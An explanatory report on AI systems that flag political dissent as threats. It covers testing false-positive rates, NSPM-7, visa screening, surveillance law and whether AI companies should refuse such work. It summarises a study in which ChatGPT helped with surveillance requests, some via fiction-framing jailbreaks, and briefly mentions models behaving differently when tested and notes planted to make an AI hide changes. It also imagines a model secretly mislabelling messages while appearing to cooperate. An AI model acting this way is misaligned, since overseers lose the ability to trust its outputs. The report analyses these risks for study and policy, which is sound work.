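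The harmless cases should include swearing, sarcasm and quoted threats. People who know the movement should label them, as community members did for the slurs. A detector that scores behaviour should be tested on records instead of sentences. For example, the test could pair the records of a peaceful marcher whose phone was off with those of someone who switched off a phone and then attacked a building.

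The harmless and hostile cases should form contrast pairs, like those suggested for training. Operators should report the false positive rate and the miss rate separately, because Wang and Song found that also counting the pairs in which a model got both cases right added almost no information.

For opposite causes, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a useful model. The company gives Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, and each pair asks for the same thing from opposing perspectives. A threat detector would need only a count of flags. Wang and Song measure the difference between groups as follows:

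excess error for a group = average over all sentences of (error for that group − mean error for the other groups)

If a detector wrongly flags 12 of every 1,000 left-wing boycott messages and 2 of every 1,000 right-wing ones, its error rate is one percentage point higher for the left-wing messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 12 per 1,000 from each side would treat them equally but make more errors.

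Rewording has to keep the facts the same. Changing "noon" to "12" does, but adding "unprovoked" to a report makes a new allegation. Testers should leave whole movements out of the training data, not just some of their posts. Vargas and colleagues built a detector of state-backed campaigns that did much worse on campaigns that were not in its training data. Testers should also keep the cases secret and replace them regularly.

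### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a detector flags none of n harmless cases. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no flags:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that the value of finding no cases also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, an operator would learn very little about errors involving strikers by testing a system on 30,000 maths problems.

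| Harmless cases, none flagged | 95% upper limit | Wrong flags this allows per million harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as in each part of Safety-Flag | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000, as in ModerationBench's safe posts | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 cases with no flags. One flag would raise the requirement to about 47,000. A detector's true rate also has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is 0.001 percent, the detector has about a 74 percent chance of producing no flags in 30,000 cases.

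*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 30,000 cases involve strikers, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate for strikers is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent for each of five forms of non-cooperation would take 150,000 cases.

Running the model on that many cases would cost about $2,400 at the price Majumdar and colleagues paid for GPT-5.6 with the full policy. Labelling the cases would cost about £67,000, assuming five annotators per case, 20 seconds per judgement and HateCheck's pay of £16 an hour. It would be cheaper to collect posts from strikes and boycotts that stayed peaceful, then have people read only the ones the detector flags.

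Producing the cases from templates would save money but weaken the evidence. In Wang and Song's results, one model's errors on sentences and their respelled versions had a correlation of 0.55. A standard correction for groups of similar cases is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of versions of each sentence and r is the correlation between them. If 30,000 cases consisted of 300 sentences in 100 versions each, with a correlation of 0.55, they would provide only as much information as about 540 independent cases. This would raise the upper limit from 0.01 percent to about 0.55 percent.

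Wrong labels also matter more when errors are rare. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that many of its classifier's apparent false positives were posts that arguably deserved a flag. If one in 1,000 cases labeled harmless is really a threat, even a perfect detector will appear to make 30 errors in 30,000 cases. People therefore need to check every flag before counting it as an error.

Even an error rate of 0.01 percent per message may be too high. Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year. If errors were independent, that person would have about a 52 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. An operator that monitors people continuously should set its target error rate per person per year.

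A capable model may also realise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and tells readers to consider the company's findings on evaluation awareness. Running an AI overseer on real traffic for a few months, without acting on its flags, would partly address this problem.

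### Measuring the consequences

The test should also record what an AI overseer does after it flags someone. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) separate detection from response. They gave four models simulated tasks, such as checking a reservation, and planted notes addressed to another AI. Some notes were harmless, while others told the AI to, for example, cancel the booking and hide the change. They recorded separately whether a model understood the note, whether it told the user, and what it did.

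When the notes were in plain text, models told the user about a message to another AI in 2 of 128 sessions with harmless notes and 16 of 128 with harmful ones. When instructed to mention any such message, they did so in 116 and 127 sessions. The models followed the instruction correctly, but it was so broad that they reported harmless notes almost as often as harmful ones. An operator that tells an overseer to report any talk of a strike should expect a similar result.

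To apply this to dissent, testers could give an overseer simulated tools for making a note, asking a question, locking an account, alerting a reviewer and contacting the police. They would then count how often harmless cases led to each response, since wrongly alerting a reviewer 20 times may do less harm than wrongly calling the police once.

A controlled experiment could measure how far reviewers defer to the software. All reviewers would judge the same harmless posts, but half of them, chosen at random, would see each post with a flag attached. If reviewers called 4 percent of the posts threatening without the flag and 19 percent with it, the flag would have added 15 percentage points. The experiment should also include some real threats, so that reviewers who clear everything do badly too. It should compare posts supporting different causes, in case reviewers trust the software more when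 it flags people they dislike. Showing reviewers the model's confidence could lead them to make more mistakes, as 84 percent of MiniMax's errors in Wang and Song's study came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Operators should also measure how long wrong flags last. A hundred that each last an hour add up to about four days under suspicion, while five that each last a year add up to five years. The average time to clear a flag is misleading because it leaves out flags that nobody clears. Operators would do better to publish the share of known wrong flags still in force after a day, a month and a year, including copies they sent to other agencies.

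### Checks after deployment

Once a detector is running, an operator can have people review random samples of flagged and unflagged cases. In the earlier example of a million people, the detector flagged 10,089, including 1,000 of the 5,000 dissenters. A random 1,000 of the flagged people would include about 99 dissenters, and a random 10,000 of the others would include about 40. Scaling both samples up gives roughly 1,000 flagged dissenters and 4,000 unflagged ones, so the false positive rate for dissenters is about 20 percent. The operator can estimate this rate without a full list of dissenters, but the reviewers would still read innocent people's records and should delete what they collect.

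Random sampling is much worse at finding missed attackers. Only ten of the 989,911 unflagged people in the example are attackers, so a sample of 10,000 has about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Reviewing the unflagged cases most similar to flagged ones, as ModerationBench did with posts that Bluesky had labelled, should be more efficient. However, it will mostly find attackers who resemble those the operator already knows about.

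Outsiders can run some checks without the operator's help. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Of 400 test sentences about Jewish people, only 200 were toxic, but one Google service flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones. All five services flagged too much counter-speech.

Hartmann and colleagues could test these services because anyone can send them text. They also found signs that some of the errors came from badly chosen thresholds, which customers can set themselves. An independent auditor of a police or workplace detector would therefore need access to the version and threshold in use and a random sample of the detector's decisions, and should be free to publish the results.

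### What appeals leave out

Operators sometimes point to the small number of decisions they overturn on appeal as evidence of accuracy. But a wrong flag appears in that figure only if the person finds out about it, appeals and wins:

overturned flags = wrong flags × share who find out × share of those who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

Suppose an operator flags 20,000 people, half of them wrongly. If 30 percent of the 10,000 wrongly flagged people find out, 10 percent of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed, the operator overturns 150 flags. It could truthfully report overturning fewer than 1 percent of its decisions, even though half were wrong. Making the appeal form harder to use would lower the reported figure further.

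Anthropic's account bans show how uncertain an error rate estimated from appeals can be. The company overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If the people who did not appeal had equally good cases, about 1.2 million of its 11.4 million bans would have been mistaken. The real number is probably lower, because people running spam accounts have little reason to appeal, but the appeal statistics cannot show how much lower.

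An auditor could estimate how many bans or flags are mistaken by reviewing a random sample of them as if each person had appealed. The auditor would need to hear from the people in the sample, since the operator's records may not contain the innocent explanation. Police may have to wait to contact them during an investigation, but a company that has closed someone's account can usually ask straight away.

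## What if the operator wants dissent flagged?

Better training and testing help only if the operator wants to avoid flagging dissenters. An operator that wants to find them can use the same methods. A model that applies whatever policy it is given, like the one Chakrabarti and colleagues trained, could just as accurately apply a policy of flagging anyone who calls for a strike.

Suppose an operator wants to find the 5,000 dissenters in a population of one million.

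| Detector | Dissenters flagged | Other people flagged | Flags the operator would call correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (60% recall, 1% false positives) | 3,000 | 9,950 | 23% |
| Stronger (95% recall, 0.1% false positives) | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |

The stronger detector flags fewer than half as many people in total, which benefits the roughly 9,000 it spares. But it finds 1,750 more dissenters, and the operator can act on its flags with much less checking. A government with the stronger detector would need far fewer officials than the 200,000 who visited households in Xinjiang.

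### NSPM-7

President Donald Trump issued NSPM-7, the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), two weeks after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. His stated aim was to stop political violence before it happens. He cited Kirk's death, two attempts on his own life, a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas, and a rise of more than 1,000 percent in attacks on immigration officers. He ordered the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate people who commit, recruit for or fund such violence, and told agencies to act within existing law.

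The memorandum also lists "common threads" behind the violence, including "anti-capitalism", "anti-Christianity" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". It directs the attorney general to identify "behaviors, fact patterns, recurrent motivations, or other indicia" that violent groups have in common. Together, these passages come close to specifying a threat detector that uses opinions as some of its features.

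Opinions make poor features because many harmless people share them. If every attacker and a quarter of harmless people were anti-capitalists, the likelihood ratio would be only 4. With one attacker in 10,000 people, an anti-capitalist would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being an attacker. The memorandum also lists trespass as a "politically motivated" terrorist act, so an official could apply the memorandum to a sit-in.

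In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the campaign group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) concede that NSPM-7 gives the government no new powers. But they report that the Department of Homeland Security has investigated people for protesting, handing out leaflets about basic rights and texting about where immigration officers were. According to ProPublica, the administration's counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 deals only with the kind of extremism the White House attributes to Kirk's alleged killer, whom it calls a left-wing radical. A detector built to that strategy could miss far-right attackers and flag left-wing dissenters.

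Local police have adopted some of the same language. In autumn 2025 a fusion centre inside the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida sent a confidential bulletin on antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement that Trump had just designated a terrorist organisation. *Local Cops Echo Trump’s “Terrorist Org” Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the bulletin described the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group, as antifa's "legal representative". It also warned about homemade magazines and about inflatable animal costumes, which it called propaganda to "soften their image", reasoning that treats a protester's harmless appearance as a disguise.

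A White House spokesperson told Sledge that the memorandum is about people and groups involved in organised political violence. The bulletin's sources included right-wing social media accounts. As with the Philadelphia bulletin on data centres, the published account mentions no automated detector.

Federal agencies may later automate the flagging of dissent. Project Salt Box's *The New Machinery of Political Surveillance* uses procurement records to argue that they have expanded their tools for collecting data and generating cases since NSPM-7. Those records can show what agencies bought or asked for, but not whom they flagged. The FBI's terrorist watch list centre is also interested in "predictive AI capabilities", according to Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*. The centre's rules forbid listing anyone solely for beliefs or activities that the First Amendment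 protects.

### Visa screening

The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" initiative looks for foreigners whose visas the government might cancel, including students who protested against Israel's war in Gaza. Amnesty International's *Tech Made by Palantir and Babel Street Pose Surveillance Threats* (2025) examines two products that might help find them.

Government documents show that US Customs and Border Protection has used one of them, Babel X, since at least 2019. It can take a name, email address or phone number and gather that person's social media posts and other data. It also estimates the sentiment and likely intent behind posts and keeps searching for new material after the first query. The agency says Babel X helps it compile information on travellers who may need further screening for possible violations of the law. The immigration enforcement agency ICE awarded Palantir a $30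 million contract for the other product, Immigration OS, in April 2025. Immigration OS helps ICE choose which cases to pursue and track people who leave the country on their own.

The documents do not show that either tool picked out a particular protester. Amnesty writes both that the tools play "a key role" in identifying people for visa decisions and that they carry "a high risk of being used" in the Catch and Revoke initiative. The evidence supports the second statement better. Palantir told Amnesty that its product did not power the initiative and did not specifically target student protesters. Babel Street, which makes Babel X, did not respond.

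Court testimony suggests that people did much of the selecting. In July 2025 Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, told a federal court in Boston that his team had gone through more than 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. The team wrote between 100 and 200 reports. In September the judge ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech.

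A much larger group of students seems to have lost their status through a crude database search. Amnesty cites reports that between 1,800 and 4,000 students had their visas revoked. Many said they had never protested. Some had had minor contact with police, such as a traffic ticket. Homeland Security officials testified in April 2025 that they had run about 1.3 million foreign students' names through an FBI crime database and found about 6,400 matches. A better proxy could have spared many of these students, but not Rumeysa Ozturk, a doctoral student whom immigration officers detained after she co-wrote an opinion piece about Gaza. A department spokesperson said Ozturk had "engaged in activities in support of Hamas", but offered no evidence.

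### The AI industry's critics

AI companies have real attackers to worry about. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) argues that the president should designate AI as critical infrastructure, as dams and hospitals are, and that the government should improve its ability to share information about threats. The threats it describes include poisoned training data, stolen models and sabotage of electricity substations. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre.

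CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that the designation would give companies access to free federal services, including real-time threat intelligence.

In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. Boguslaw treats Americans for Responsible Innovation as part of an industry campaign, whereas CyberScoop simply calls it a nonprofit.

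The campaign for the designation is well documented, but its alleged purpose is not. There is some reason for concern, since private intelligence firms already sell reports on opposition to data centres. Boguslaw (2026) found that one firm, RANE Network, offered such a product to the federal energy regulator. If companies and police shared more threat information, these reports could circulate more widely. Congress or the president could reduce that risk by limiting the sharing to information about attacks, preparations for attacks and credible threats of violence.

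### Do AI models refuse to help?

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, such as profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and planning camera networks. Half were plain, and half used jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction.

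| Type of request | Number | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60%) |
| With a jailbreak | 55 | 40 (73%) |

When Hussain repeated the 22 unsuccessful plain requests with a standard jailbreak added, ChatGPT helped with eight more. The table's two rows cover different tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much jailbreaks matter.

ChatGPT helped least with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18 requests) and most with systems that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12). In response to a science-fiction story, it wrote a working program to scan a company's network for talk of unionisation and alert managers. In another case, it said it could not help suppress dissidents, then described how an AI system would identify protest organisers.

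These rates do not show how often ChatGPT helps real secret police. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT and warns that the results apply only to those requests. One person labelled the answers, though two AI models agreed with at least 84.5 percent of the labels. Hussain ran each request once on ChatGPT's free website between March and May 2026, and OpenAI does not disclose which version the site was using. Some requests also had legitimate uses, and much of the information was probably available elsewhere.

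The study mostly concerns help with building surveillance systems. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model refuses to act as the detector itself. That use may be harder for the model to recognise as harmful. A manager who wants to punish strikers could ask a model to label every message that mentions stopping work, and a union might make the same request to study its own campaign.

Companies can sometimes look at several requests together. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China after they had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool would send reports on human rights protests to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning other accounts, including one whose user wanted help with a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. These bans show that OpenAI catches some misuse,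 but not what share. They also may not stop a project, since OpenAI's investigators believed the protest-monitoring tool ran on a version of Llama, a Meta model anyone can download.

The companies' usage policies forbid much of this. Anthropic's policy, as of September 2025, banned predictive policing, tracking people's communications without their consent, and selecting content for a government to censor. OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned using only profiling or personal traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. But Anthropic can make exceptions for government customers, and a policy has little effect if neither the model nor the company recognises what a customer is doing.

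### What the law forbids

Three existing laws restrict records or predictions that a government could use against dissenters.

| Law | What it forbids | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 28 CFR Part 23, a US federal regulation | Keeping intelligence on someone's political views or associations, unless it relates directly to a crime and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved | It covers only certain federally funded systems that police forces share, and police usually treat unverified tips as outside it |
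| US Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights | It exempts records pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity, and does not protect foreigners on student visas |
| EU AI Act | Using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Systems that use other relevant facts may escape the ban, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security |

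The word "solely" creates a similar gap in the EU's ban, OpenAI's policy and the FBI's watch list rule. An operator who wants to flag someone for their politics can add a second feature, such as an old arrest, and argue that politics was not the only reason.

American courts have also disagreed about how long the Privacy Act's law enforcement exception lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the anti-war website Antiwar.com because keeping it no longer served an authorised law enforcement activity. An appeals court in Washington had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep such a record if it was relevant when collected. Under the 1996 rule, an agency that mistakenly suspects someone can permanently keep a file on their politics.

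The European Court of Human Rights gave its clearest ruling on technology and dissent in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently using live facial recognition. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration.

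The software seems to have identified the right man, so a more accurate system would have produced the same result. The European judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. They held that using facial recognition on a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society, but did not rule out using it against serious crime. The judgment came almost four years after the arrest. By then Russia had left the European human rights convention and passed a law against enforcing the court's new rulings.

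### Three safeguards

Refusal by a model or its maker can work before anyone is hurt, but it is also the easiest safeguard to get around. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance, so Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard. But a government can train its own model or use a downloaded one, and simple word lists are enough to find a publicly announced strike. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the Trump administration has also ordered the military to avoid depending on any supplier that could cut off its AI.

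Courts can order a government to stop, which a company cannot do. In August 2026, groups including the libertarian Cato Institute argued in a court brief that NSPM-7 directs agencies to target activity that the Constitution protects, according to Protect Democracy's *New amicus brief criticizes NSPM-7-authorized surveillance* (2026). But people can rarely challenge surveillance they do not know about, and even when they do know, they may have no case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's monitoring of lawful political activity because the plaintiffs claimed only that it discouraged them from speaking, without showing any more specific harm.

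Not collecting the data is the strongest safeguard where possible, because it still works if the operator's intentions change. A state that keeps no central record of phone locations cannot send an alert when a phone disappears from it. But investigators sometimes need old records to trace an attacker. The Sacramento ruling on electricity records is a reasonable compromise, since it ended bulk searches but not disclosures for an ongoing investigation.

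This safeguard helps people who want privacy more than people who organise in public. A union has to announce its strike, so anyone can collect the announcement. Governments can also buy data they did not collect, so a ban on government collection would have to cover purchases from data brokers as well. EPIC, an American privacy group, warns that AI would let agencies analyse billions of pieces of data about innocent people and infer their religion, politics and associations.

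### Should companies overrule elected governments?

The main objection to refusal is that nobody elected AI companies, and voters cannot remove the board of OpenAI or Anthropic as they can a president. If a government lawfully decides that it needs a tool to prevent political violence, a few executives in San Francisco should not have a veto. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also denied that the military wanted to spy on Americans, saying that the Pentagon is "not the FBI" and does not want to intrude on people's privacy.

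The usual reply is that a company that declines to sell something does not overrule anyone. The government can still buy from a competitor, build its own system or ask the legislature for new powers. The company is practising lawful non-cooperation, much like the customers who boycotted the stores in Mississippi. Nor does winning an election entitle a government to break the constitution, and voters can hardly remove a president if the opposition is afraid to organise.

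This reply is convincing as long as the refusal is open and the government has alternatives. It would be much weaker if only one company had a model that could do an important task, because refusing would then be close to a veto. It would also fail if a model pretended to cooperate while mislabelling messages to protect protesters. Officials could not contest a refusal they did not know about, and a model that secretly mislabels messages could also protect an attacker.

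Companies are not neutral judges of dissent, especially protests against AI. A company that refuses to help a government monitor anti-war marches might still welcome police reports on people who oppose its data centres. Its refusals would deserve more trust if it published the rule behind them and applied it to its own critics.
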